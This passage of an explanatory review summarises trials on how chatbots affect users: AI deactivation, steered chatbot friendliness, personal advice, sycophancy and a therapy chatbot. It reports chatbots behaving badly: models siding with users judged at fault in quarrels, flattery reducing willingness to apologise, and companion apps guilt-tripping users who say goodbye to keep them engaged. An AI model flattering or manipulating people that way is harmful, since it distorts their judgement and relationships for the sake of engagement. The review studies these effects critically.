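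OpenAI paid part of the participants' compensation through a research grant. The researchers state that they chose to study ChatGPT before receiving the grant and that OpenAI had no role in the analysis. The result is also unwelcome for the company, so bias in its favour is a minor concern.

### Who would quit, and who else would have to

The trial covers only people who were willing to give up AI for $40 a week, or about $173 a month. Based on the median and average that Brynjolfsson and colleagues report, roughly a quarter of US users would refuse that amount. The share is probably higher among people who use ChatGPT every day, since frequent users value AI most, and some software developers have been unwilling to work without AI even for a study. The trial therefore probably leaves out the people who rely on AI most. Quitting might increase their human contact more, but they would also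 lose more of the benefits they get from AI.

Each participant also quit alone, while most of their friends and colleagues presumably kept using chatbots. If a whole office quit, people would be asked for help as well as asking for it, and the effect on loneliness could be larger. But colleagues who had to answer a lot of questions might prefer that everyone went back to ChatGPT. The researchers surveyed only the people who quit, so they don't know how the people asked for help felt about it.

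Zhao and colleagues consider giving up AI impractical and, given its benefits, undesirable. They suggest instead designing assistants that encourage contact between people, and judging them partly by whether they do. For instance, an assistant could answer a question about a family recipe and suggest asking the relative who used to cook it. The trial didn't test such a design, and users might find these suggestions irritating, but a developer could show them to a randomly chosen group of users and count how many follow them.

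## Friendlier chatbots and attachment: a four-week trial in the UK

Companies can choose how friendly to make their chatbots. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) tested how that choice affects users. The researchers work at the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI. They paid just over 2,000 UK adults to talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 people talked to it once and answered the same questions a month later.

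Unlike the MIT and OpenAI trial, this one varied how much the chatbot acted like a friend. The warmest version joked, claimed to have feelings and experiences, told users about itself and showed an interest in the relationship, while the coldest was formal and impersonal.

Every participant used Llama 3.1 70B, a model Meta released in July 2024 that anyone can download and modify. The researchers built the friendlier and colder versions of it partly with a Claude model dated February 2025 and published their results on 1 December, so the trial took place between those dates.

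### How a steering vector works

The usual way to make a chatbot friendlier is a prompt, a written instruction to be warm and personal. Kirk and colleagues instead changed the model's internal calculations. A language model converts each piece of text into a long list of numbers, called activations, and updates them in a series of layers. After the last layer, the numbers determine which word is likely to come next. A steering vector is a list of the same length, which researchers add to the activations at one layer:

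new activations = old activations + λ × steering vector

The multiplier λ (lambda) controls how friendly the model's replies are. Positive values make them friendlier, negative values make them colder, and zero leaves the model unchanged.

To find the right list of numbers, or vector, the researchers had three language models write thousands of test cases, each with a friendly reply and a cold one. If a user mentioned a job interview, for example, the cold reply might list common questions, while the friendly one might add that the chatbot was nervous for the user. A training program then adjusted the vector in small steps, without changing Llama's own settings, until adding the vector made the friendly replies more probable and subtracting it made the cold ones more probable.

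The trial used five doses of warmth: −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. Drug researchers use the same design, called a dose-response trial, to test whether raising the dose keeps helping. If people like some warmth but find a lot of it creepy, a trial that compared only the coldest and warmest versions might find no difference and miss the peak in between.

Prompting controls a chatbot's friendliness less precisely than steering does. When Kirk and colleagues prompted GPT-4o for the same range of friendliness, its score on a ten-point scale rose by 0.78 points per unit of dose, compared with 2.39 for the steered Llama. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came closer, at 1.83. Users can also override a prompt more easily. In simulated conversations, requests to be less friendly cut the prompted models' scores by about four points but moved the steered model's scores by less than 0.25. With a prompted model, a participant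 in a month-long trial who disliked chatty replies could have asked for plain ones and in effect switched arms.

The researchers ran that check at doses of 1.5 and −1.5, which are stronger than any dose in the trial, so the milder versions may have been easier to change through conversation. The unsteered model changed about as easily as the prompted ones, which is why the main analysis compares the two friendlier versions with the two colder ones and leaves out the middle version.

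The vector changed the model's sycophancy as well as its friendliness. The model's score on sycophancy tests rose from 37% at a dose of −1.5 to 89% at 1.5, so the trial can't fully separate the effects of warmth from those of flattery.

### Liking and wanting

Addiction researchers distinguish between liking something (getting pleasure from it) and wanting it (being driven to seek it out). The two usually go together, but a smoker may crave cigarettes long after they stop being enjoyable.

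Kirk and colleagues measured liking by asking people after each conversation how engaging and likeable the chatbot was. Their main measure of wanting was how sad people felt each week when the conversations ended. They also asked people before and after the trial how interested they were in AI companionship. The table shows how many points higher the friendlier versions scored than the colder ones, on scales from 0 to 100.

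| Measure | Friendlier minus colder |
|---|---|
| Likeable | +7.4 |
| Engaging | +5.4 |
| Helpful | +0.2 (not significant) |
| Sad when conversations end | +6.0 |
| Feels understood and connected | +10.3 |
| Relies on the chatbot | +2.7 |
| Comfortable sharing personal information | +2.5 |
| Likely to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 |
| Sees the chatbot as a friend, not a tool | +14.5 |
| Thinks AI seems conscious | +11.0 |
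| Believes AI is conscious | +4.9 |

All the differences except the one in helpfulness remained statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests. But the friendlier chatbots were compared with deliberately cold ones, and some of each difference may come from the cold versions putting people off. Making an ordinary chatbot a little warmer would probably produce smaller differences.

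### From an 11-point lead to a 4-point lead

After the first conversation, people rated the friendlier versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones. After the twentieth, the lead was 4 points. The friendlier versions lost about 0.17 points per session while the colder ones gained 0.19, so the gap closed by 0.36 points each time:

11 − (19 × 0.36) ≈ 4

Slightly more than half of the change came from people finding the colder chatbots more appealing after a month of use, and the rest came from their finding the friendlier ones a little less appealing. The friendlier versions were not rated clearly more helpful at any stage, which suggests that people could distinguish how pleasant a chatbot was from how useful it was.

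The dose-response curve peaked at 0.5, meaning that people preferred a moderately warm chatbot to both a cold one and the warmest one. The researchers compare this to the "uncanny valley", the discomfort people feel at robots that look almost human. They found no sign that the warmest version was less coherent, so its warmth more likely explains its lower ratings.

Commercial chatbots are already close to the peak. Kirk and colleagues had GPT-4.1 rate the friendliness of replies from 100 models released between 2023 and 2025. Friendliness rose by about one point a year on a ten-point scale, and the median model released in 2025 was as friendly as the trial's chatbot at a dose of 0.27.

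The researchers also randomly assigned people to talk about either personal and emotional topics or UK policy. Emotional conversations were about 2.7 points more engaging at first, but this advantage disappeared too, and over the month people rated them 4.3 points less helpful. In a third random assignment, some people got a chatbot that could draw on earlier conversations. This made no difference to how much people liked the chatbot, although 84% of those given one with a memory noticed that it was personalized.

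### Ratings from first conversations

Companies train chatbots partly on which replies people prefer, and they usually collect those preferences within a single conversation. A company that tested these versions for one day would have measured an advantage nearly three times as large as the one that remained after four weeks, and so would have had too strong an incentive to make its chatbot friendlier. This helps explain how short-term feedback could have misled OpenAI about its GPT-4o update, even if users rated honestly.

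Gausen (2025) drew the same lesson in *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, a talk on the institute's research, warning that training on short-term preferences may select features that harm users later. The trial clearly shows that early ratings overstate later approval, but it is weaker evidence of later harm, because a feature can lose its appeal without harming users.

A month-long test might not change a company's decision, either. The friendlier versions were still ahead after 20 conversations, so a company that cared only about engagement would choose them anyway. The longer test would matter more to a company that also cared about something else, such as avoiding a rise in sycophancy. Such a company might accept that rise for an 11-point gain but not for a 4-point gain.

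Each participant in the trial also rated only one version of the chatbot, whereas companies collecting preferences for training data often show people two replies side by side. People who compare a warm reply directly with a plain one may react more strongly to the difference, or may notice sooner that the warm reply has no extra content.

### Sadness at parting

Sadness at the end of conversations rose in every arm, by about 1.9 points a week on average, and it rose somewhat faster with friendlier versions of the chatbot. People also felt less understood by the chatbot as the weeks went by, especially if it was friendly, whereas one would expect people to feel more understood as a friendship grows.

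Most of the rise in sadness came in the final week, when people were about to lose the chatbot. Attachment should show then, but people were also answering a different question than in the first week, when they rated the end of a set of conversations that would resume on Monday. A jump at the end is weaker evidence of a growing craving than a steady climb would have been. Sadness is also an imperfect measure of wanting, since people can be sad to leave a place they don't want to return to.

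To measure attachment with more than questionnaires, the researchers told participants that the chatbot's servers would be shut down and let them either say goodbye or finish immediately. Pay was fixed, so saying goodbye took extra time for no extra money. 44% chose to say goodbye, and they reported more sadness than the others (66 points against 36).

The results on goodbyes don't clearly confirm that friendliness causes attachment. People said goodbye most often to moderately warm versions, but the planned comparison between friendlier and colder versions found no significant difference, because many people also said goodbye to the coldest one. Kirk and colleagues suspect these people were curious about how it would respond. About 16% of them felt worse about the chatbot afterwards, compared with 2% to 3.5% of those who said goodbye to the other versions.

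Of the people who had talked to the chatbot only once, 28% said goodbye. This comparison isn't randomized, but it suggests that many goodbyes were simply polite.

The increase in interest in future AI companionship is better evidence of wanting. Friendlier versions raised this interest by 5.8 points (confidence interval 3.2 to 8.5), and emotional conversations raised it by 7.4. A single conversation had no detectable effect a month later. *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (2026) argues that people who receive emotional support from AI become more inclined to seek it from AI again, even if they were using a general-purpose chatbot and weren't looking for a companion.

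Gausen told her audience that people "actually sought more AI companionship even as they were enjoying it less". The trial can't show that people sought more, because the researchers set the number of conversations and asked only what people expected to do later. Interest also doesn't always last. A quarter of the Character.AI users who replied to Zhang and colleagues' follow-up about a year later had stopped using chatbots.

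### One extra person in 20

The averages could hide a minority who came to like the chatbot less but found it increasingly hard to leave. Kirk and colleagues therefore estimated each person's trend over the month and sorted people into four groups.

| | Sadder at parting over time | Less sad at parting over time |
|---|---|---|
| Liked the chatbot more over time | 44.8% | 12.7% |
| Liked the chatbot less over time | 23.4% | 19.1% |

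The researchers describe the 23.4% as showing signals of dependency. Friendlier versions produced one extra case of this pattern for every 20 people who used them instead of the colder versions. Having emotional conversations with a friendlier version produced one extra case for every 12 people, compared with discussing politics with a colder version. Because people were randomly assigned, these figures are fairly good evidence that friendliness causes liking and wanting to diverge.

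The 23.4% figure is less alarming than it looks, because it counts anyone whose liking trended down and whose sadness trended up, however slightly. Overall, 68.2% of people grew sadder at parting and 42.5% came to like the chatbot less. If the two changes were unrelated, about 29% of people (0.682 × 0.425) would show both. The actual share is lower, so for most people liking and wanting still changed in the same direction.

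Participants with poorer social health at the start showed more interest in AI companionship afterwards, although they found the conversations less engaging. Heavy users of AI, religious people and people from ethnic minorities also scored higher on several measures of attachment. But the researchers ran 104 tests of whether particular groups reacted more strongly to the combination of a friendly chatbot and emotional conversations, and none was significant after correction. These groups seem to respond more to chatbots in general, at least over a month.

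### A month of conversations and mental health

Participants completed standard questionnaires before and after the trial. Kirk and colleagues combined the results for depression, anxiety and well-being into a score for emotional health, and those for loneliness and social connection into a score for social health.

The friendlier versions had no detectable effect on emotional or social health. Compared with the colder versions, they changed emotional health by −0.02 SD (confidence interval −0.10 to 0.06) and social health by 0.05 SD (−0.04 to 0.13). These intervals are narrow enough to be informative, unlike those of the smaller companion trials. If a friendlier chatbot improves emotional health over a month, it probably does so by no more than about 0.06 SD, roughly the gain people got from leaving Facebook.

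People's mood after a conversation was 2.9 points more positive with a friendlier version than with a colder one, but the improvement from friendlier versions faded over the month.

The topic mattered slightly more than the chatbot's manner. People assigned to emotional conversations ended the month with emotional health 0.09 SD worse than people assigned to politics (0.02 to 0.17). Both groups had the AI, so the difference must come from the topic. This gives some support to the idea that dwelling on personal matters every day contributed to the harm in the French trial, along with the AI.

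Another possibility is that talking about politics helped people. The politics group ended the month with slightly better emotional health than people who had talked to the chatbot only once, while the emotional group ended with about the same emotional health as those people. Kirk and colleagues therefore describe emotional conversations as a possible missed opportunity rather than a direct harm. The comparison with people who talked to the chatbot once isn't randomized, and it fits poorly with the abstract's statement that a month of extensive use "conferred no discernible benefit". The finding that making the chatbot friendlier brought no discernible benefit is firmer.

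### Friend, tool or conscious being

Friendliness had its largest effect on how people thought about the chatbot. Most still saw it as more of a tool than a friend, but those given friendlier versions rated it 14.5 points closer to the "friend" end of the scale. The difference appeared by the end of the first week and then stayed about the same.

At the end of the month, the researchers also asked participants whether AI in general seems conscious when they interact with it, and whether it really is conscious, has emotions and self-awareness, and feels pleasure and pain. Friendlier versions raised scores for seeming conscious by 11 points and for really being conscious by 4.9. Among people who had a single conversation, scores for really being conscious barely differed (0.6 points). Most participants remained sceptical.

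Belief that AI really is conscious rose steadily with the chatbot's warmth, although people liked the moderately warm version most. The belief may have risen because the warmer versions claimed feelings and experiences, and some people gave those claims a little weight. The researchers asked about this belief only at the end, so they can't rule out that the colder versions also made people more sceptical.

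The shift is a reason for concern whether or not AI systems are conscious. All the participants talked to the same underlying model, and its makers could have given any of them the warm version or the cold one. Friendliness that someone can raise or lower by changing a multiplier is poor evidence of what AI systems in general feel, yet it changed participants' opinions on that question within a month.

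### Assigned conversations and everyday use

Kirk and colleagues preregistered the trial. Dropout is a much smaller problem than in the ChatGPT deactivation experiment, since 89% of the daily group completed the trial. It is less clear how well the results apply to people who choose their own chatbot.

The researchers needed a model whose internals they could alter, which ruled out the leading commercial ones. They used Llama 3.1 70B, which was much smaller than the best models of 2025 and is now more than two years old. People might enjoy talking to a newer model more and tire of it more slowly. They might also find it more useful, in which case its friendliness could affect their ratings less.

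Paid participants also had to come back every weekday, even if they were bored. In ordinary life, people can stop using a friendly chatbot when they tire of it, or talk to it late into the night if they love it. The trial allowed neither, so it may overstate how quickly warmth loses its appeal among people who choose to keep using a friendly chatbot, and it could hardly detect compulsive use. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that, without being paid, people might not use a colder chatbot long enough to grow to like it. Participants also had weekly conversations about moral dilemmas, giving to charity and whether to continue with the study, and the conversations about continuing could have affected how they felt about leaving.

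Some users react much more strongly than these participants did. Boles (2026), in *Chatbot attachment issues*, reports that some people grieve when an update changes their AI companion's personality. Companies can also design companions to retain users. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* cites an audit of six companion apps, five of which responded to users' goodbyes with manipulative tactics, such as making them feel guilty. These tactics increased engagement.

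Sadness when a month of chatbot conversations ends is a mild sign of attachment, far short of addiction. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) describes a review of 12 studies that found meaningful bonds with robots and chatbots but no convincing evidence of true attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction. Part of the difficulty is measurement. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026) compared several of the available questionnaires with young adults' own accounts of depending on AI and found that they did not always match.

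The trial also found no sign that friendlier chatbots worsened people's mental health. Kirk and colleagues think the more likely danger is that heavy use crowds out better activities, which five to ten minutes a day would rarely do. Someone who chats with a bot for two hours every evening instead of seeing friends, for example, may lose a lot.

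## Personal advice from chatbots: whether people follow it and whether it helps

People also ask chatbots for advice about problems such as a sore back, a dull job or a quarrel with a sister. This advice can matter more than a chatbot's friendly manner because people may act on it after the conversation ends, and their actions affect others. To find out whether the advice helps, researchers have to learn whether people followed it and how things went afterwards, and both are hard to observe.

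### Twenty minutes with GPT-4o

*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a July 2025 trial of 2,302 UK adults. Most of the researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute, which also took part in the friendliness trial. Each participant talked to the May 2024 version of GPT-4o for 20 minutes. In eight of the nine arms, participants discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, and in the control arm they talked about a hobby or interest.

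The eight advice arms covered every combination of three choices: whether the researchers told GPT-4o to emphasise safety, whether they told it to suggest specific steps, and whether they gave it the participant's personal details. About 95% of participants answered questions two to three weeks later about what they had done and how they were doing.

Of the people who had discussed a problem, 75.6% said they had followed the advice, compared with 59.5% in the hobby arm. The table shows how the groups differed on a well-being score that combines ten questionnaires about mood, symptoms, sleep and social life. Such scores usually have a standard deviation of about 1, so the differences are small.

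| Comparison | Right after the conversation | Two to three weeks later |
|---|---|---|
| All advice arms minus hobby arm | −0.09 (−0.15 to −0.03) | −0.02 (−0.07 to 0.04) |
| Advice with personal details minus hobby arm | −0.07 (−0.13 to −0.01) | 0.00 (−0.06 to 0.06) |

Talking about a problem left people feeling slightly worse than talking about a hobby, but the difference had disappeared by the follow-up. The researchers also checked whether a few people had got much worse, which average scores could miss. In every arm, symptoms of depression or anxiety became clearly worse for roughly 6% to 8% of people. Without the hobby arm for comparison, a reader might have blamed the advice for those cases.

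The paper's full title ends "but it does not improve their well-being", which claims more than the result supports. Like the MIT and OpenAI trial, this one had no comparison group without a chatbot. General well-being is also a poor measure of whether advice helped. If someone wants to know how to ask for a pay rise, the natural test is whether they got one, and even a good rise might hardly change a well-being score that also covers sleep.

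### Why so many people "followed" advice about hobbies

In the advice arms, 75.6% of people said they had followed the chatbot's advice, a high share for a 20-minute conversation. Most people in the hobby arm said the same, though they hadn't come with a problem. Some of them probably had followed its advice, since GPT-4o made about 0.4 suggestions per exchange even in these conversations, and someone who heard about a new board game may well have bought it. Others may have said yes because almost anything can count as following advice, or because they thought the researchers hoped to hear it. If people in the advice arms said yes for these reasons too, 75.6% overstates how many of them acted.

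The gap of 16 percentage points between the arms (interval 10 to 22) is more trustworthy than either arm's figure, because both groups answered the same question. But it shows only that people report following advice about a problem more often than advice about a hobby.

People's reports that they followed the advice also don't show what they would have done anyway. A man with a sore back who is told to walk more may already have planned to. People were more likely to report following advice that had surprised them, which is weak evidence against this explanation. A better test would add an arm in which people write down their problem and their own plan without a chatbot, and would measure walking with phone step counts instead of self-reports.

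People who said they had followed the personal advice also improved more in well-being by the follow-up, by 0.11 points, but the same comparison in the hobby arm gave 0.17 points. Hobby advice is unlikely to help people more than personal advice, so the likelier explanation is that people who act on suggestions, or say they do, tend to report feeling better. The 0.11-point difference is therefore weak evidence that the advice works, although a company could easily present it as proof.

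Luettgau and colleagues also had GPT-4o grade how consequential and how hard to reverse the main piece of advice in each conversation was. More than 60% of people reported following advice even when the stakes were high, but little of the advice seems to have been bad. A filter trained on professionals' ratings checked every reply, and the researchers later judged 0.09% of the replies to be potentially harmful. Without the filter, 22 of the 2,302 participants would have seen at least one of these. The participants mostly had ordinary problems, so this is weak evidence about the risk to someone in a crisis.

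### Chatbots that know the user

Of the three choices the researchers varied, only the use of personal details changed how often people reported following the advice. With personal details, 77.7% said they had followed it, compared with 73.6% without. Well-being at the follow-up was also 0.05 points higher with personal details (0.01 to 0.08), but people who got personalised advice did no better than those who had talked about hobbies. The researchers think personalisation offset a small harm from dwelling on a problem, which fits the figures.

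Commercial chatbots have much more information about their users, gathered over many conversations, than GPT-4o had in that trial. *Tailored to you*, by Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026), tested personalisation over five days of conversations about relationships. One group's chatbot received summaries of their earlier conversations. Another group's chatbot received a profile that Gemini 3.1 Pro had written from a long questionnaire. The control group's chatbot had no information about them. The analysis covers 992 people who finished, out of 1,107 who began.

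Personalisation made little difference. People felt closer to the chatbot each day and found it more competent and useful, but these ratings rose about as fast with a chatbot that knew nothing about them. A company that saw such ratings rise after launching a memory feature could wrongly credit the feature.

On the first day, people with either personalised chatbot were less inclined to take its advice than the control group, by 0.35 to 0.41 SD. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that a chatbot may feel intrusive if it seems to know things about a person too soon. This can't fully explain the result, because the chatbot with a memory had nothing to remember that day. As the researchers note, its instructions already differed from the control version's, and those may have put people off. The result doesn't contradict the rise that Luettgau and colleagues found, which concerned what people said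 they had done weeks later.

The conversation logs again differed from what people reported. Disclosure of personal facts and feelings increased faster over the five days among people whose chatbot had a memory than in the other groups, but they didn't describe their conversations as more intimate. This finding was exploratory, and the difference in the average number of disclosures just missed statistical significance.

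After five days, people in the control and memory groups were less comfortable asking acquaintances, friends and experts for advice than at the start, but people whose chatbot had the questionnaire profile showed no such drop. The researchers suggest that a chatbot working from a profile seems more like a machine, and so less like a substitute for a friend, but this is a guess. The drop is also uncertain evidence that the chatbots did harm. Every group talked to one, so the drop could have come from spending five days thinking about difficult relationships.

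### Taking the user's side in a quarrel

Advice can also fail because the adviser agrees too readily. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models requests for advice and descriptions of things people had done or planned to do. The models endorsed people's actions 49% more often than human respondents did. Even when readers on a Reddit forum had judged the writer of a post to be in the wrong, the models took the writer's side 51% of the time.

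They then ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two, participants imagined being the person at fault in one of four Reddit disputes and read a reply that either endorsed or disapproved of what they had done. GPT-4o had sided with the person at fault in all four disputes. In the third experiment, 800 people each described a real quarrel of their own and discussed it for eight rounds with a model that either took their side or did not. The table shows how the sycophantic replies affected two ratings, each on a scale from 1 to 7.

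| Experiment | "I was in the right" | Willing to apologise or make amends |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, warm or machine-like tone | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined dispute, reply labelled as human or AI | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Own quarrel, live conversation | +1.04 | −0.49 |

The tone of the reply made no significant difference to either rating. This helps interpret the UK friendliness trial, where warmth and sycophancy rose together. At least in a quarrel, telling someone they did the right thing seems to affect their judgement whether or not the chatbot sounds friendly. Telling people the reply came from an AI didn't protect them from this effect either, although they trusted it less than a reply they thought a person had written.

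People nevertheless rated the sycophantic replies 9% to 15% higher in quality, and rated themselves about 13% more likely to return to the model that wrote them. Cheng and colleagues conclude that this preference creates "perverse incentives for sycophancy to persist".

The experiments show that a chatbot's verdict can change how people see a quarrel, but it is less clear whether approval or disapproval caused the change. The researchers compared a chatbot that approved of the user with one that disapproved, so some of the difference may come from criticism making people more apologetic. They left out a neutral version because people often took neutral replies as approval.

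It is also unclear whether being less willing to apologise was a bad result when people discussed their own quarrels. Most readers had agreed that the person in the imagined disputes was at fault, but nobody knew who was at fault in the real ones. A woman whose brother keeps borrowing money and not returning it may be right to stop apologising to him. The researchers asked about intentions straight after the conversation, so the experiments don't show how many people later made up. The closest they came to measuring behaviour was having participants write a letter to the other person. In these letters, 75% admitted fault or apologised after the disapproving replies, compared with 50% after the sycophantic ones.

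### Three weeks of agreement

Researchers dealt with some of these problems in five studies of 3,075 people, run between January and April 2026. In the longest, they divided 1,364 US adults into four arms. Participants in three of the arms had 12 conversations over three weeks with the November 2024 version of GPT-4o, about situations such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. The researchers chose topics on which the user might be about to do something unwise, because flattery should matter most there.

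One arm used a sycophantic version of the model, and another used a challenging version that pointed out flaws in the user's reasoning. In the neutral arm, the model wrote an ordinary reply, and a second step removed any validating language. The fourth arm used no AI for the study.

By the end of the trial, people who used the sycophantic version of the chatbot were nearly as likely to want advice on personal matters from it as from close friends and family. They were also less satisfied with their social lives than people who used the neutral version, averaging 5.51 on a 7-point scale compared with 5.70, a difference of 0.20 SD. The two groups spent about the same amount of time with other people and had similar moods.

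The researchers think people's standards changed. Users of the neutral version felt more understood by the people in their lives than by the chatbot, by 0.56 points. With the sycophantic version, the gap was 0.13 points. In a mediation analysis, this narrowing accounted for about 41% of the drop in social satisfaction. Random assignment supports the claim that the sycophantic version narrowed the gap, but not that the narrower gap lowered satisfaction. The ChatGPT deactivation trial has the same limitation.

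Another of the five studies gives some support to the idea. After a single conversation, people who had used the sycophantic version expected to need more effort to make a friend or relative understand the same problem. A further experiment with 1,099 people gave evidence against a different explanation, that the sycophantic chatbot turns users against the people they quarrel with. People didn't blame the other person more after talking to it than after talking to the neutral version.

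The neutral arm also raises some doubt about how far Cheng and colleagues' results apply to ordinary flattery. Over the three weeks, users of the sycophantic version were more certain of their views than users of the challenging version, but not significantly more certain than users of the neutral one. Being challenged may therefore affect people's certainty more than being flattered does. Alternatively, the neutral version may have sounded like approval, as Cheng and colleagues found with their own neutral version.

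The arm without AI provides only a limited comparison. Its members completed the first and last surveys and had nothing to do in between, so, as in the French trial, even a clear difference from this arm might come from dwelling on personal problems and not from the chatbot. They also couldn't be compared on whose advice people preferred, because the weekly questions about this concerned the particular chatbot each person had been using. The drop in social satisfaction comes from comparing sycophantic with neutral AI, so it doesn't show that either group was worse off than it would have been without a chatbot.

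### Choosing between three chatbots

In the last of the five studies, 500 participants each described a personal situation and had a short conversation about it with each of the three versions, which were labelled only A, B or C and came in random order. They then picked the one they would most like to keep talking to. The sycophantic version got 54.6% of the votes, plus or minus about four percentage points, compared with about a third expected by chance.

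People who chose it were more likely than the others to say that it understood them best, but no more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice. Those who chose the challenging version more often said that its advice was objective.

Together, the two studies are unusually direct evidence that people can prefer a chatbot style that benefits them less. Most research on this question compares what people like in one product with how users of another fare. The researchers used the same three chatbot styles in both studies, letting one group choose among them and assigning another group at random. The style most people chose left people less satisfied with their social lives than the neutral style did.

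The evidence is still modest. The loss was a fifth of a standard deviation on one measure, which the researchers had preregistered as exploratory, and nearly half of people chose another version. The people who chose were also not the ones who used the chatbots for three weeks, so those who like flattery may not be those it harms. They chose after only three exchanges with each version. In the friendliness trial, warmer chatbots had lost much of their early advantage after 20 conversations, and people might tire of flattery too. Letting participants switch versions at the end of the three weeks could have tested this.

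### Whether users want still more flattery

Two other experiments suggest that people want agreement only up to a point. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave 1,500 people a series of decisions from a set of 30, such as how to invest money or how much to give to a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning, then made their decision either straight away or after talking to an ordinary chatbot or a more sycophantic one.

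The ordinary chatbot gave 63% more arguments for a person's leaning than against it. Yet talking to it brought people who leaned in opposite directions 0.22 SD closer together than no conversation did. Of 249 experts surveyed, 82% had expected AI advice to push them further apart. The more sycophantic version brought people together less, but didn't drive them further apart than having no chatbot. People also rated the sycophantic version less useful and less enjoyable. They were slightly less willing to use it again, though this difference was only marginally significant.

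Conlon and Schwardmann criticise Cheng and colleagues for having no comparison group without AI, and their own design is clearly better on this point. They show that a biased adviser can still leave people less one-sided than no adviser, presumably because it mentions things they hadn't thought of. But dividing money in an experiment is very different from a quarrel with one's husband, in which people have more to defend and the chatbot is given only one side of the story.

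*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) found a similar limit with GPT-5.4 mini. The study randomly assigned about 400 people to the ordinary model, one of two sycophantic versions, or an "objective" version told to put accuracy before agreement. Half the participants discussed topics such as a four-day working week, and the others got feedback on emails they had written.

People found the objective version less respectful and less satisfying than the others. But in a separate test where a simulated user kept arguing for a wrong answer, it was 82% accurate, compared with 60% for the ordinary model and 9% for the most sycophantic version. The sycophantic versions were not rated significantly higher than the ordinary model, but with about 50 people per version in each study, this is weak evidence that extra flattery makes no difference.

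These results are easier to reconcile when the comparison conditions are considered. Cheng and colleagues compared approval with disapproval, and the choice study compared it with a model whose validation had been removed. Commercial chatbots don't normally behave like either alternative. Conlon and Schwardmann, and Naveed and Fain, both started with an ordinary model, which already flatters users, and found no benefit from adding more flattery. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that existing models may already be near the level of flattery users like best.

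If that is right, companies have little reason to make chatbots more sycophantic, but they may lose approval if they make them less so. This is less worrying than a race towards ever more flattery, but users would still get more agreement than may be good for them. The tendency also has exceptions. The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew did well in A/B tests before its flattery caused an outcry.

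### Whether people may choose comfort

Validation from a chatbot may not be a problem. People who call a friend after a terrible day at work often want sympathy rather than a list of their mistakes, and adults are entitled to want the same from a chatbot. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) reports that some ChatGPT users valued its validation as therapeutic support, while others feared that it would endorse bad decisions. Anat Perry, a social psychologist who did not take part in the research by Cheng and colleagues, told Scientific American that validating comments make us "feel good" (*AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships*).

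The choice study lends this argument some support. People who picked the sycophantic chatbot mostly valued feeling understood and didn't claim that its advice was better, so they may have known what they were getting. The loss of 0.19 points on a 7-point scale is also small enough that a sensible person might accept it for company when they feel low.

In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, people often described the sycophantic model as "objective", "fair" or "honest", so their high ratings don't show that they knowingly chose comfort over impartial advice. After three weeks, users of the sycophantic version were also in no better mood than users of the version that challenged them.

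Chatbot advice can also affect people who didn't choose to use it, such as a sister who doesn't get an apology. Myra Cheng told Stanford University (2026) that she worries people will "lose the skills" to handle difficult social situations. None of these trials measured such skills, so her concern is untested, but losing them would affect friends and relatives as much as the user.

The case for letting users choose is strongest when they know what each option does and the choice mostly affects only them. It is much weaker as a defence of a default that most users never picked, or of a company that treats high ratings as proof that its advice was good. Researchers could repeat the choice study to test how much of the preference remains when users know what they are choosing. Half the participants would choose between A, B and C as before, while the other half would first learn which version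 tends to take their side and how its users felt about their social lives after three weeks.

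## Therapy chatbots and symptoms of depression and anxiety

Some developers build chatbots that try to deliver a course of psychotherapy for depression or anxiety. Researchers test them with the questionnaires clinicians use to track symptoms. The usual one for depression is the PHQ-9, on which people rate how often in the past two weeks they have had each of nine problems, such as poor sleep or little interest in things. Each is scored from 0 to 3, for a total between 0 and 27. The GAD-7 covers seven symptoms of anxiety in the same way, for a total between 0 and 21. A total of 10 or more on either questionnaire indicates at least moderate symptoms. Because people report their own symptoms, knowing which treatment they got can affect their scores.

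### Four weeks with Therabot

Michael Heinz, Nicholas Jacobson and colleagues at Dartmouth College published the best-known trial in *NEJM AI* in March 2025. It tested Therabot, a chatbot they had been developing since 2019. Most earlier therapy chatbots followed scripts, but Therabot uses a language model to generate its replies. The team trained the model on expert-selected dialogues that drew on cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), which teaches people to question unhelpful thoughts and change their habits.

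The researchers recruited 210 US adults through online advertisements. All had clinically significant symptoms of depression or generalized anxiety, or a high risk of an eating disorder, and many had more than one of these problems. The researchers randomly assigned 106 people to use Therabot and 104 to a waiting list. The app prompted its users every day for four weeks, and they could keep using it without prompts for another four weeks.

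National Elf Service's *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms* gives the results of the Therabot trial. The table shows how much more the Therabot group improved than the waiting-list group.

| Extra improvement with Therabot | After four weeks | After eight weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Depression (PHQ-9) | 3.5 points | 3.7 points |
| Anxiety (GAD-Q-IV) | 0.84 SD (0.38 to 1.30) | 0.79 SD (0.32 to 1.26) |
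| Weight concerns (WCS) | 0.82 SD (0.26 to 1.37) | 0.63 SD (0.07 to 1.18) |

The effects are large, many times the gain from leaving Facebook, but the confidence intervals are wide. Only seven people dropped out, so attrition is a minor concern.

Dartmouth's announcement, *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025), made the effect look even larger by reporting that depressive symptoms fell by 51% on average, a figure that covers only the Therabot group. That group's PHQ-9 scores fell by 7.93 points over eight weeks, which implies a starting score of about 15.5. Scores in the waiting-list group fell by 4.22 points over the same period. If that group started at a similar level, its symptoms fell by about 27% without Therabot, so more than half of the reported improvement would probably have happened anyway.

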